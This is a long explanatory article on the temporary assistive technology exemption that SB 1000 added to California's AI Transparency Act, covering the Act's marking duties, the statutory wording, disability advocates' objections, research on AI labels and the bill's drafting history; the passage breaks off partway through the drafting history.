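# The assistive technology exemption in California's AI Transparency Act (SB 1000)

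## What did California's AI Transparency Act require before and after SB 1000?

The California AI Transparency Act is a state consumer-protection law that requires developers of generative AI to mark the images, video and audio their systems produce, so that people can find out where the material came from. SB 1000, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, rewrote much of the Act and added a temporary exemption. Until 1 January 2029, none of the Act's duties apply to a generative AI system "designed to primarily function as assistive technology", which roughly means a tool that helps people with disabilities do what they otherwise could not. From that date, developers of these systems must also mark their output, and every mark must state whether the system that produced the content is assistive.

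The exemption frees developers from duties created by bills that California passed in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2713 (Wicks)* (2026) describes the plan behind them as labeling all AI-generated content "fake", labeling much of real content "real", and showing people the labels online.

### SB 942 and AB 853

Senator Josh Becker's *Senate Bill No. 942* (California Legislature, 2024) created the Act. It defined a "GenAI system" as an AI that can generate synthetic text, images, video or audio emulating the structure and characteristics of its training data. A "covered provider" was anyone who produced such a system, if it was publicly accessible in California and had more than a million monthly visitors or users.

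A covered provider had to offer users the option of a manifest disclosure, a label that a person can easily perceive and understand, such as a caption on a picture or a spoken notice in a recording. It also had to put a latent disclosure in the images, video and audio its system created, whether or not users wanted one. A latent disclosure is a machine-readable mark that people do not normally see or hear. Finally, the provider had to run a free tool that anyone could use to check whether its system had made a given file. Such a tool reads provenance data, which is information about where a piece of content came from and how it has changed since.

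*Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, moved the start of these duties from 1 January to 2 August 2026 and added duties for companies other than developers. From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must look for provenance data in what people post and show it to users, and websites that offer AI models for download may not knowingly offer one that fails to place the required disclosures. From 2028, makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders must build a comparable mark into new devices, switched on by default, so that genuine recordings also include a record of their origin.

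### What SB 1000 rewrote

The original marking duties lasted about eight weeks. SB 1000 was an urgency measure and took effect when signed. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, warned companies already complying with the Act that they would need to revisit many of their arrangements. The table compares the Act as it stood in August 2026 with the final text of SB 1000, published by the news organisation CalMatters (2026).

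| | August 2026 | After SB 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those whose system has over 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users | Anyone whose system is publicly accessible in California |
| Manifest disclosure | Provider must offer it | No duty |
| Latent disclosure | In content the system created | In content the system created or altered, except by minor modification |
| Free checking tool | The provider's own "AI detection tool" | A "disclosure verification tool", the provider's own or a qualifying third party's |
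| Licensee whose changes break the marking | Provider revokes the licence within 96 hours | Within 72 hours provider ends the licensee's access or sends a notice; the licensee then has 96 hours to fix or stop using the system and report back |
| Entertainment exclusion | Video games, television, streaming, films and "interactive experiences" without user-generated content | Video games without user-generated content |
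| Assistive technology | No exemption | Exempt until 1 January 2029 |
| Ordinary penalty | $5,000 per violation, each day separate | The same |

"Minor modification" covers a closed list of edits, including cropping, resizing, changing colours, converting a file to another format and removing background noise from audio.

The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026) reproduces Becker's argument that visible labels lead people to trust whatever has no label and suspect whatever has one, whether or not they should. The committee added that such labels would be easy to fake. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, an advocacy group, objected to removing the visible label, saying it is still the most accessible way for a consumer to tell where something came from. The change probably matters little to a person who speaks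 through a generated voice, because SB 942 had left the visible label to the user's choice and SB 1000 kept the compulsory mark.

SB 1000 also tied the marks more closely to technical standards. AB 853 required platforms to read provenance data only if it was in a widely adopted format, and Becker worried that developers would embed marks that no platform would ever read. He overstated the gap a little, since SB 942 already required latent disclosures to be "consistent with widely accepted industry standards". But the Act's definition of provenance data didn't mention standards until SB 1000 added that the data must be in a format that complies with, or can work with, widely adopted specifications from an established standards body.

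A latent disclosure must now convey the following, either directly or through a link to a permanent website:

- the name of the covered provider
- the name and version of the GenAI system
- the time and date when the system created or altered the content
- a unique identifier
- whether the system created or altered the content
- from 1 January 2029, whether the system is designed to primarily function as assistive technology

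SB 1000 added the last two. The mark must also be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with, and it must work with the provider's verification tool. The whole duty applies "to the extent it is technically feasible", whereas SB 942 attached a similar qualifier only to particular requirements. The Act does not define feasibility. SB 1000 also deleted the definitions of "latent" and "manifest" but still uses the phrase "latent disclosure". The old meaning, "present but not manifest", is still the natural reading, but it now rests on ordinary usage and the Act's history.

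The marking duty does not cover text. TechInformed noted when the Act took effect that a system that generates text can meet the definition of a GenAI system, but the Act's duties apply only to images, video, audio and combinations of them. SB 1000 did not change this. On the plain wording, a sentence that an AI program drafts for someone does not need to be marked while it stays on the screen as text. If a GenAI system then reads the sentence aloud in a synthetic voice, the duty applies because the result is audio content.

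### One audio clip, from generator to listener

Suppose that in January 2027 someone uses a public voice generator that is not an assistive tool to turn a sentence into ten seconds of audio. The provider's software must attach the latent disclosure before the user downloads the file, and there are two common ways to do this.

One is metadata, structured information that accompanies a file. A photograph's metadata may include the camera, the time and the place. The clip's metadata would include the provider, the system and the other required items. The other is a watermark, which in audio is a change to the sound itself, too slight for a listener to notice but detectable by software.

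Neither metadata nor a watermark is secure on its own. According to TechInformed, the metadata format from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that the Act does not name, makes tampering evident, but anyone can still remove the data. If someone does, software that finds a watermark can look up a copy of the metadata stored elsewhere. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026) notes that ordinary file compression and editing programs can strip watermarks. People can also forge them by running a real picture or video through a generator that returns it unchanged except for the mark. The same method would presumably work on a genuine voice recording.

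Now the person posts the clip on a large social network. The Act counts a social media, file-sharing or mass messaging platform, or a search engine, as a "large online platform" if it had more than two million unique monthly users during the preceding 12 months. AB 853 set out the platform's duty, but AB 2713 replaced the wording before it could take effect. Copyright owners had feared that AB 853 would encourage users to download other people's films and music along with the provenance data. Newsom signed AB 2713 on the same day as SB 1000, so platforms must follow the text in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) from 1 January 2027.

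Under that text, the network must detect whether the clip carries provenance data. Its interface must indicate whether the data or a digital signature shows that a GenAI system generated or substantially altered the clip. The interface must also name the system and clearly show whether provenance data and signatures are present. Users must be able to inspect the data, which the network can display, link to on another site or offer as a download. As far as technically feasible, the network may not knowingly strip the data. It need not show personal information, and it can ignore data that does not fit widely adopted standards.

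The mark therefore lets a listener who hears nothing unusual in the clip find out on the network that a machine generated the voice, and which system did it.

Someone who receives the same clip by email has no platform to do this for them, but can upload it to the provider's disclosure verification tool or paste in a link. The tool must report whether that provider's system created the clip or altered it beyond a minor modification. It must also report any system provenance data it finds, which is data that cannot reasonably be tied to a particular user. It may output personal information only with the express consent of the person concerned. A negative result is weak evidence that a recording is genuine, since another company's system may have made it or somebody may have removed the mark. The Act excludes telecommunications and broadband services from its definition of a large online platform,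 so phone companies do not have to display provenance data for calls.

### Why the user threshold matters here

Removing the million-user threshold may be the change in SB 1000 that matters most for assistive technology. The Senate privacy committee said the removal was meant to reach people who download and modify open-source systems. Becker added that adopting current provenance standards costs little compared with developing a model.

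Neither the Senate nor the Assembly privacy committee connected this change with accessibility tools, but the connection is easy to infer. Specialised software for people with a particular disability tends to have a small market, and many of its makers would have had far fewer than a million monthly users, so SB 942 did not treat them as covered providers. Under the new definition, a two-person company that offers a generative voice app to people who cannot speak is a covered provider as soon as the app is publicly accessible in California. Without the exemption, such a company would have had to comply from the day Newsom signed the bill.

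Becker's cost argument also doesn't fit that company well. A firm that adapts an existing open model may have spent very little on development, so the cost of marking is larger by comparison. Depending on the product, some of the burden might be lighter than it looks, because the firm could send users to a third party's verification tool and the model it builds on may already place marks.

In August 2026, the Act already covered voice services with more than a million monthly users, whether or not those users had disabilities. If such a service qualifies as assistive technology, the exemption removes duties that had already begun.

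The Act's penalties are substantial for a young company. The ordinary penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day of violation counts separately. Thirty days of unmarked output would therefore cost a covered provider at least $150,000, and a full year about $1.8 million. Those figures assume one violation a day, but the Act does not specify whether several unmarked clips on the same day would count as several violations, so the total could arguably be higher. Only the Attorney General, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue for the penalty, and they also recover their legal costs if they win. A false claim that a system is assistive technology carries a separate, higher penalty. According to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), widening the group of covered providers might bring more cases to court.

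Under SB 1000, a lawsuit that a public lawyer filed before the bill took effect cannot continue if the rewritten Act would allow the same conduct. A developer of assistive technology sued in August 2026 over unmarked audio would presumably benefit, because the Act no longer applies to its system.

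## What does the assistive technology exemption say?

The exemption is one sentence, section 22757.5(b) of the Business and Professions Code. In the final text of SB 1000, which CalMatters published, it exempts any GenAI system "designed to primarily function as assistive technology" from the whole California AI Transparency Act until 1 January 2029. Section 22757.1(b) defines assistive technology, but the Act doesn't define "designed" or "primarily", and SB 1000 set up no procedure for approving systems. A developer has to decide for itself whether its system qualifies, and a public lawyer who disagrees has to go to court.

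### An exemption or a delay?

The sentence has an end date but no start date. SB 1000 took effect when Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, so the exemption began that day and will last two years and three months. It will then end automatically unless the Legislature passes a new bill to extend it.

The Legislative Counsel, whose office writes the official digest of each California bill, described the provision as a "delay" in the Act's operation. Morrison Foerster called it a "Temporary Assistive Technology Exemption". Both descriptions fit, because a developer has no duties under the Act for a qualifying system until 2029, when those duties begin.

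The word "delay" fits small developers best. A company with a few thousand users had no duties under the old Act, and its duties for an assistive system will start late. The exemption is closer to a suspension for a developer with more than a million monthly users, whose duties began on 2 August 2026, stopped on 30 September and will resume in 2029.

### Which duties stop

The table lists the duties that would apply to a qualifying system without the exemption. The last duty falls on websites rather than developers, and it is less certain whether the exemption covers it.

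| Duty | Section | Until 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Put a latent disclosure in images, video and audio | 22757.3(a) | No duty |
| Offer a free disclosure verification tool and collect feedback on it | 22757.2(a)–(b) | No duty |
| Limit the use of personal information from the tool, and the personal information required for access to the tool or the system | 22757.2(c)–(d) | No duty under the Act |
| Notify licensees of their obligations, respond to known breaches within 72 hours and report unresolved ones to the Attorney General | 22757.3(b) | No duty |
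| Hosting sites: do not knowingly offer unmarked systems for download (from 1 January 2027) | 22757.3.2 | Probably no duty |

Until 2029, assistive providers are exempt from section 22757.2(d), a privacy rule that forbids a provider to make access to its system depend on personal information "beyond what is strictly necessary to comply with this chapter". The rule is awkward for services that make voice clones (synthetic voices modelled on recordings of a particular person), because they need the recordings to work but not to comply with the Act. A court would probably look for a more sensible reading, but exempt providers don't need one. Their users lose whatever protection the rule offers and must rely on other privacy laws.

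The ban on falsely presenting a system as assistive, which carries a $50,000 penalty, still applies because a system that doesn't qualify for the exemption is subject to the Act.

The Act doesn't stop an exempt provider from marking its output. A provider might do so to prepare for 2029, or because it sells a general product built on the same software. A voluntary mark doesn't have to meet the Act's standards, so it could be easy to remove or could omit some of the required information. The Act leaves the choice to the provider and doesn't let users demand a mark or insist that it be left out.

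Voluntary marks could also affect posts on social media. Starting in January 2027, large platforms must show users the provenance data in posted content, and this duty doesn't seem to depend on whether the provider had to add the data. If a person posts a clip of speech from an exempt app that marks its output, the platform may therefore have to identify the voice as AI-generated.

### Do hosting sites benefit too?

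SB 1000 did not amend AB 853's rule for websites that offer AI models for download. According to AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025), a hosting site "shall not knowingly make available a GenAI system that does not place disclosures" under section 22757.3. The rule applies whether or not the site charges for downloads.

If a developer uploads a speech model designed for people who cannot speak, and the model doesn't place disclosures, the hosting rule read alone seems to forbid the site from offering it. The rule contains no exception for models that aren't required to place disclosures.

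The site may probably offer an exempt model. The exemption removes the whole chapter for a qualifying system, and the hosting rule is part of the chapter. The Legislature could also easily have limited the exemption to covered providers, but it didn't. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025), writing before the exemption existed, described the hosting rule as covering systems that do not place the disclosures "required" under the Act. If that is right, the rule doesn't cover an exempt model, because the Act requires no disclosures from it. It would also be odd to let a developer release an unmarked assistive model but forbid websites to distribute it.

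A site might still refuse the model, because it would have to judge from the developer's description whether the model was really designed for disabled people, and may not want to risk being wrong. The word "knowingly" gives some protection, but the Act does not specify whether a site acts knowingly if it knows only that a model places no marks, or whether it must also know that the model isn't exempt.

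### A system, not a person or a use

The exemption depends on the system that produces the content. If someone who has lost their speech uses a general-purpose voice generator, the provider must still mark their audio, even if they use the generator for every conversation. The provider of an exempt system doesn't have to mark a clip, even if the person who made it has no disability.

This makes the rule easier to administer. A provider doesn't have to ask users about their health or build software that detects why somebody wants a sentence read aloud. But the rule excludes disabled people who rely on mainstream products, perhaps because those are cheaper or sound better.

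The exemption's effect also depends on which software counts as the system. The Act defines a GenAI system as an AI that can generate synthetic content, which sounds more like a model than the app around it. If an assistive app sends typed sentences to another company's general-purpose voice model, that company's system creates the audio, so the company must still mark it and the app's users hardly benefit from the exemption. The app maker could argue that the system is its whole product, since the definition of assistive technology includes a "product system". Even if a court agreed, the model's provider would still have duties for its own system.

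An app maker that licenses a general model and modifies it may be in a better position. If the modified version is designed primarily as assistive technology, the Act doesn't apply to it, and removing the marks shouldn't count as a breach that the original provider must act on. A cautious provider might still require marking in the licence.

### Where the definition comes from

The Act's definition of assistive technology has two parts. The first covers an item, piece of equipment or product system "used to increase, maintain, or improve functional capabilities of individuals with disabilities", whether people buy it commercially, modify it or customise it. The second covers services that directly help a disabled person choose, get or use such an item. A GenAI system that mainly makes training videos for users of speech devices could therefore qualify, even though users don't speak through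 it.

In its June 2026 analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection traced the definition to section 19461 of the Welfare and Institutions Code. The definition matches the section's text in FindLaw's *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code* (2025), apart from trivial differences such as "any item" instead of "an item". Because SB 1000 copied the words instead of referring to section 19461, a future amendment to that section would not automatically change the Act.

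Section 19461 defines terms for loans involving the state's Department of Rehabilitation, where the broad definition comes with other limits. A borrower's household income must not exceed the level for moderate-income families. A physician or the department must have certified the disability, and the technology must be necessary for independent living. SB 1000 did not add any of these conditions to the Act.

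The wording almost certainly comes from federal law, although neither California definition cites it. The U.S. Code's *§ 3002. Definitions*, part of the Assistive Technology Act, defines an "assistive technology device" in the same words as the first part of California's definition, and an "assistive technology service" in nearly the same words as the second. California combined the two into one term and left out the federal list of example services, which includes customising devices and training family members.

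ECTA Center's *Federal Definitions of Assistive Technology* traces the device definition to a 1988 Act of Congress, which predates generative AI products by decades. Federal special education law uses nearly the same definition but excludes surgically implanted medical devices. California's Act does not exclude them, so a system that generates speech from a brain implant could qualify.

A California court might find the federal statute useful on points the Act does not address, though the statute is not binding. For example, the Act does not define disability, whereas the federal statute adopts the definition in the Americans with Disabilities Act. The federal statute also has a separate term, "universal design", for making products that people with the widest possible range of abilities can use. That distinction somewhat supports the view that a mainstream product doesn't become assistive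 technology just because it is accessible.

### "Designed to primarily function as"

The exemption covers only systems "designed to primarily function as" assistive technology. Without those words, it could cover most of the large general-purpose systems, because the definition of assistive technology depends on how people use a thing. For example, a general chatbot that describes photographs to a blind person improves that person's functional capabilities, so it arguably counts as assistive technology when they use it.

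The word "designed" points to what the developer set out to make. Evidence of that might include the interface, the choice of features, testing with disabled users and the developer's plans. An earlier version of SB 1000 referred to products "primarily marketed and intended to facilitate accessibility", but the final text omits marketing from the test. Advertising could still be evidence of what a developer designed, but it presumably can't turn a general voice generator into an assistive one.

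The exemption is harder to apply when a system's actual use differs from its design. Suppose a company builds a voice generator for people with speech disabilities, but nine-tenths of its users end up being podcasters. If the word "designed" decides the question, the system remains exempt. A government lawyer could argue that it no longer functions primarily as assistive technology. The first reading seems closer to the text, which makes the function part of the design, but it would let unmarked audio spread widely. The exemption is also written in the present tense, so a company that redesigned the product for podcasters could lose it.

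The word "primarily" allows secondary functions, so an app can probably include a few entertainment voices and remain exempt. The Act sets no percentage and does not specify whether to count features, users or hours of use.

The video game exclusion next to it, in section 22757.5(a), uses a stricter test. It covers a product, service, website or application that provides "exclusively" video games that users did not generate, so a service that also offered something else would not qualify. This exclusion depends on what a product provides, whereas the assistive exemption depends on what a system's makers designed it to do. The game exclusion is narrower than the original version, which the Assembly committee said answered the video game industry's concerns about SB 942. It is permanent, while the assistive exemption lasts a little over two years.

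### August and September 2026

The Act began to operate on 2 August 2026, although the Office of Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) gives the date as 1 August. SB 1000 was still pending. In June, the Assembly committee had described the bill as an update to make before the Act's August start date, but the final votes came on 25 and 27 August, and Newsom signed it more than a month later. The Act therefore had no exemption for assistive technology for the 59 days from 2 August to 29 September.

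Only developers above the old million-user threshold risked penalties. If one had left its assistive system's audio unmarked for the whole period, the penalties would have reached $295,000, counting one violation a day.

Section 22757.4(c) bars plaintiffs from continuing earlier lawsuits over conduct that is now lawful, so it would end a suit filed in this period over unmarked assistive speech. It does not mention suits filed later. On a narrow reading, a city attorney who sued in August would have to drop the case, but one who waited until October could sue over the same audio. The Legislature probably did not want that. The developer could also rely on the exemption itself, since August 2026 is "before January 1, 2029" and the sentence has no start date.

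The city attorney could answer that courts usually presume new laws do not apply to past conduct. They could add that the Legislature would not have needed a special rule for pending suits if the exemption already covered past conduct. The second argument is weak, because that rule also covers conduct that SB 1000 made lawful for other developers, such as not offering a manifest disclosure. The developer seems to have the better case, but the text does not settle the question.

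## Why did disability advocates object to labelling assistive speech?

The objection on record came from one organisation, Disability Rights California, a legal advocacy group for people with disabilities. In a letter dated 9 June 2026, it warned the Assembly's privacy committee that SB 1000 could make a disabled person's own speech seem machine-generated and could reveal that the speaker is disabled.

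### The letter of 9 June 2026

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted four sentences of the letter in its analysis of the bill. In them, the organisation argued that the bill did not adequately account for people who use generative AI as assistive technology, particularly those whose ability to speak is affected by disabilities such as ALS and cerebral palsy. It wrote that AI voice tools "function as a substitute for natural speech" for these people. They use the tools to deal with service providers, take part in professional or public discussion and talk to people in private life.

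Disability Rights California argued that labelling assistive speech "risks mischaracterizing human-authored speech as synthetic content", so that a listener thinks a machine is talking when a person is. It also argued that a label "may inadvertently disclose a person's disability status", which would be a privacy problem even if the listener understood who wrote the words.

Disability Rights California suggested exempting audio-based assistive technology. This was narrower than the exemption Newsom signed, which also covers images and video, though the quoted sentences don't mention an end date. Senator Becker at first preferred to add an item to the mark to identify assistive systems. The organisation's formal position was "support if amended", so it didn't oppose marking AI content in general.

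Disability Rights California was the only disability organisation among the groups whose positions the committee listed, and the bill does not seem to have been one of its major campaigns. Its *Public Policy* (2026) lists the year's priority bills, on subjects from special education to housing, but not SB 1000. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), nobody mentioned assistive speech when the committee heard the bill on 16 June, and the only witness on the bill spoke for Google and Adobe.

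### Who speaks through a generated voice?

ALS, or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, is a progressive disease of the nerve cells that control movement. Patients eventually lose control of the muscles in the mouth and larynx, as Boston College's *Figure of Speech* explains, but many can still compose sentences. Cerebral palsy is caused by abnormal brain development or damage to the developing brain, and it affects movement from early childhood. If it affects the muscles used for breathing, voice or articulation, a person may be hard to understand or unable to speak. Dembosky (2025), in *How people are using AI-generated voices to regain speech*, reported that some people with oral cancer also use AI-generated voices.

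People in this position use augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), which includes signing, picture boards and devices that speak typed words aloud. Some of them can speak to some extent. *Aging Up AAC* (2024), a study of autistic adults who use AAC apps, describes tools that can supplement a person's speech as well as replace it.

Estimates of how many people use AAC or could benefit from it range from about 0.5% to 1.5% of the population, or roughly 200,000 to 600,000 people in California. The number who speak through generative AI must be much smaller, since many rely on signs, paper or older synthetic voices. The California Department of Rehabilitation helps run a state programme that demonstrates and lends six speech-generating apps on iPads to people who cannot speak or have difficulty speaking. Boston College says several thousand people worldwide have preserved their voices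 with help from John Costello, a speech pathologist at Boston Children's Hospital, or clinicians he has trained. Most of them have ALS, and not all have an AI clone of their voice, since cloning is only the latest method.

To make a voice clone, the person reads a prepared script aloud while they still can, and software uses the recordings to build a model of their voice. When the person later types a sentence, the model generates audio of that voice speaking it. Someone who can't use their hands can type by looking at letters or words on a screen while a camera tracks their eyes. Unlike a stored recording, a clone can speak sentences the person never recorded.

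Mass General Brigham describes an experimental system that doesn't require typing. It translates the brain activity of Casey Harrell, a 45-year-old man with ALS, into words, which a computer speaks in a version of the voice he had before the disease.

Voice cloning doesn't suit everyone. A person with severe cerebral palsy may never have had a clear speaking voice to record. In *Let's Look Before We Leap*, Zisk and Niemeijer (2025) note that costs have fallen for people with the right device, language and speaking ability, but often remain high for others. They add that some AAC users don't want a voice like their own, sometimes because of gender, or because they have come to identify with a particular computer voice. Alyssa Hillary Zisk, an AAC user, leads AAC research at AssistiveWare, a company that makes AAC apps, and David Niemeijer is its chief executive.

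### What would "AI-generated" tell a listener?

If a person with ALS typed a sentence and a voice clone spoke it, everything in the Act's mark would be true, because the sound is synthetic. Disability Rights California feared that listeners would assume the words were synthetic too.

The fear is reasonable, partly because the committee that received the letter described the policy as labelling generated content "fake". A sentence that a person types and a cloned voice reads aloud is no more fake than a document printed by a computer.

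The label would also not show who chose the words or whether the owner of the voice agreed to its use, which is what a listener most needs to know. If a patient messaging a friend and a criminal imitating that patient used the same voice service, the labels on their messages could be identical except for the time and the identifier.

Still, the letter's phrase "human-authored speech" doesn't fully describe what some of the tools produce. An AAC app can use a large language model to correct typing mistakes, finish a sentence or draft a whole reply. Zisk and Niemeijer warn that such models may produce text that doesn't match what the user meant or how they write, a particular risk for AAC users, who tend to have unusual vocabularies. They think a literate user can check the draft and decide whether the saved effort is worth it, but someone still learning to read may not be able to. *AI, communication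 aids and the challenge of authentic authorship* (2025) also advises against adding language models to speech devices uncritically, partly because of concerns about authorship.

Other people can also type messages for a cloned voice to speak. Boston Children's Hospital's *Guiding Principles on Voice Cloning and Integration into Augmentative Communication Technologies* (2026), the rules of its ALS communication clinic, include comments from patients and families about what should happen to a voice after its owner can no longer use it. One relative wanted a man's cloned voice to give a toast at his daughter's wedding even if he had died by then. Another wanted her partner's voice to say "I love you babe", as he used to say all the time. One patient objected, "I don't want messages created in my voice that I never really said".

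The mark is the same whether the user typed the sentence, a language model drafted it or a widow composed it, because it records only what the system did to the audio. So Disability Rights California was right that "AI-generated" is a poor guide to authorship, though removing the mark doesn't tell listeners who wrote the words either.

### Do AI labels make people less trusting?

Labelling work as AI-generated usually lowers people's opinion of it, at least a little. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises 13 preregistered experiments (the researchers published their plans in advance) with more than 3,000 participants. Disclosing the use of AI reduced trust because people saw the work as less legitimate, whether or not they already suspected AI. In another study it covers, 565 people rated identical paintings lower on liking, beauty, novelty and meaning when they were labelled "AI-generated"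 rather than "human-created".

An experiment with news headlines comes closer to the letter's argument. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that the label "AI-generated" made people rate headlines as less accurate and made them less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or AI had written them. The researchers attributed this to readers taking the label to mean that AI had produced everything without human supervision, which is almost exactly the mistake Disability Rights California predicted for assistive speech.

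The damage may be limited. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested a label modelled on government rules and found that it had limited effects beyond perceived accuracy. The setting also matters. In a study reviewed in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), Jakesch and colleagues showed people identical Airbnb host profiles, all written by humans, and told them that either a person or an AI was the author. The AI attribution lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of both kinds. That condition applies to a social media feed but not to a face-to-face conversation.

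None of these experiments tested assistive speech. The closest is *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026), in which participants acted as moderators for a fictitious social network, using real and synthetic speech clips. Each clip, real or synthetic, had an even chance of carrying the label "This originates from a verified source". The researchers chose a positive label because of earlier arguments that such cues may build trust better than a bare disclosure. The study therefore did not test the label the letter objected to, but it suggests an alternative. A platform could display "the account holder wrote these words", although the Act's mark contains nothing to verify that claim.

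The size of the effect for AAC users is hard to guess. If people distrust AI content because they assume nobody supervised it, they have less reason to distrust a man with ALS whom they know to be typing. But Zisk and Niemeijer write that AAC users "already face assumptions that we are not the source of our own communication", and an AI label could seem to confirm that prejudice. Although they were not writing about California's Act, this is probably the best reason to take the letter's first argument seriously, since the listener's error would affect people whose authorship others already doubt.

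More precise wording might help. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* cites research showing that a label's wording, placement and appearance affect how people interpret it. For a sentence that a person typed and software spoke, "Voice generated by AI" is more accurate than "AI-generated". California's rules for platforms don't require that wording, but they don't appear to prevent a platform from choosing it.

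### When would a mark reveal a disability?

People don't hear a latent disclosure, so the letter's privacy argument applies only when software reads the mark and somebody sees the result. The table shows what would happen from January 2027 if there were no exemption and an AAC provider marked its audio.

| Situation | What happens to the mark | Who might learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| Face-to-face conversation | Nobody hears it, and there is usually no file to check | Almost nobody |
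| Phone call | The phone company doesn't have to display it | Almost nobody, unless someone records the call and a watermark survives |
| Audio file sent by email | It may still be in the file | A recipient who uses the right verification tool |
| Voice message on a large messaging platform | The platform probably has to display it | The recipients |
| Video on a large social network, with the original audio file as its soundtrack | The network must display it if it survives editing | Anyone who sees the post |

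The messaging row covers only large services that let people send content to more than 100 users at once, according to the definition in the final text of SB 1000 published by CalMatters. The duty applies to content "distributed on" the platform, which could include a voice message to one friend, although the Legislature may have had mass mailings in mind.

If a woman with ALS uses her tablet to order coffee, the barista can see that she is using a machine to speak, so a mark in the audio would reveal nothing new. Most of the everyday exchanges described in the letter are probably like this, which makes the privacy argument weaker for live speech than the letter implies.

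That evening she exports a narration from the same app, lays it over some holiday pictures and posts the video. Her cloned voice sounds natural and she doesn't appear on screen. If the mark survives, the platform must name the system to viewers. If the company makes only speech aids, its product's name alone suggests that she can't speak, so the rule that platforms need not show personal information may not help her.

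The result could be different again if a friend filmed her at the café. The phone would record the sound through the air, so the video would lose any metadata and perhaps the watermark. The Act requires new phones to mark their own recordings from 2028. If the friend had such a phone, the café video could carry a sign of authenticity and the holiday video a sign of AI, even though she wrote the words in both and the same clone spoke them.

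Some people are already open about using assistive speech. ASHA Voices' *AI Voices Helping AAC Users* features Jules Rodriquez, a podcast host and occasional stand-up comedian with ALS, who talks openly about using AI for his voice. The risk of disclosure is greater for someone who sends a recorded introduction to an employer, or who publishes audio under their own name without mentioning a disability.

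The letter's two arguments also conflict. If a platform reports only that AI generated the voice, viewers may well take the video for ordinary machine narration, which protects the speaker's privacy but encourages them to doubt that she wrote the words. If it reports that the voice came from an assistive tool, viewers have a reason to believe a person wrote the words, but they also learn that the speaker is probably disabled. The item the Act adds to marks in 2029 makes the second outcome more likely. Disability Rights California's preferred solution, no mark at all, avoids both problems.

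Public agencies might also read the marks. A week after the hearing on SB 1000, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) analysed SB 1159, a bill to stop AI systems from counting as members of the public who can comment on government decisions or request records. The bill would let agencies use the Act's verification tools to check whether AI was "present". A recorded comment from an AAC user could give a positive result even though she wrote every word. The committee proposed an amendment to protect people who use AI, including assistive technology, to take part, as long as they do so about as often as an ordinary person would. The amendment would leave the mark in place but address the letter's first concern by limiting what officials could conclude from it.

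### The case for marking assistive speech anyway

A mark is most useful if people can rely on it being there. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee opened its analysis of SB 1000 by observing that recordings can be "powerful evidence of the truth". The Assembly committee gave examples of fakes, including a video call in Hong Kong on which criminals impersonated a multinational company's chief financial officer and other staff, after which the company lost $25.6 million, and a fake audio recording of a candidate that spread days before a 2023 election in Slovakia. Neither case involved assistive technology, but a good voice clone sounds the same whether or not the app that made it was designed for assistive use.

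Gaps in labelling can also mislead people. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* reviews research that found that when only some disputed items carry a warning, the others seem more credible. The effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy. If AI labels work similarly, listeners might trust unmarked assistive speech more because other synthetic audio is labelled. That would be fine for a patient's own message, but it would also help anyone who used the same app to deceive.

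Without a mark, investigators would also lose a possible way to trace a clip to the company and perhaps, through its records, to the account that made it. A mark could help an AAC user prove that a disputed message did or didn't come from their own device.

Some patients have good reason to want such protection. In comments that Boston Children's Hospital collected, one person said that all their bank accounts use voice identification and that they wanted "rigid control" over access to the clone. Another feared that a son with a mental illness might create messages in their voice after they died. These people weren't asked about marking. Marks might not help much with a bank, since a watermark would have to survive the phone line and the bank would have to check for it. If the bank blocked calls with AI marks, it would also block customers who use their own clones to speak.

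The clinic relies instead on control over who can use the voice. It encourages patients to name a custodian and to decide whether anyone may use the voice to create new messages after the patient's death. It normally refuses to install a clone on a device that the patient doesn't own. If it makes an exception, the device must come back to the clinic when the patient stops using it, so staff can remove the voice.

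The case for marking seems strongest for exported files that sound like a particular person, because they can be shared without the speaker present and fool someone. The case is weak for speech that a device plays aloud to someone in the room. The exemption treats both alike, and so would the audio exemption that Disability Rights California requested, at least as the committee summarised it.

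## How did the exemption get into the bill, and what did industry ask for?

SB 1000 exempted accessibility tools when Senator Becker introduced it on 9 February 2026. He removed the exemption six weeks later, and the Assembly added a different one on 21 August, ten days before the Legislature's deadline for passing bills. The published committee analyses name only one organisation that asked for an exemption, Disability Rights California. The technology companies and trade groups that commented on the bill wanted other changes.

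CalMatters publishes the successive texts with their changes. The table shows how each one treated accessibility tools.

| Version | Treatment of accessibility tools | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February | Exempt if "primarily marketed and intended to facilitate accessibility" and designed to stop people downloading or storing the output | No end date |
| 26 March | No special treatment | |
| 9 June | Must mark output, and every mark must state whether the system is assistive | From signing |
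| 21 August | Exempt if "designed to primarily function as assistive technology"; false claims banned | Until 1 January 2029, when the June rule begins |
| 30 September (the Act) | Same as 21 August | Same |

### The no-download condition

The February bill already removed the million-user threshold, which brought small developers under the Act. It also exempted makers of accessibility tools, but only if they designed their products to prevent generated content from being "downloaded, stored, or otherwise appropriated", as far as technically feasible.

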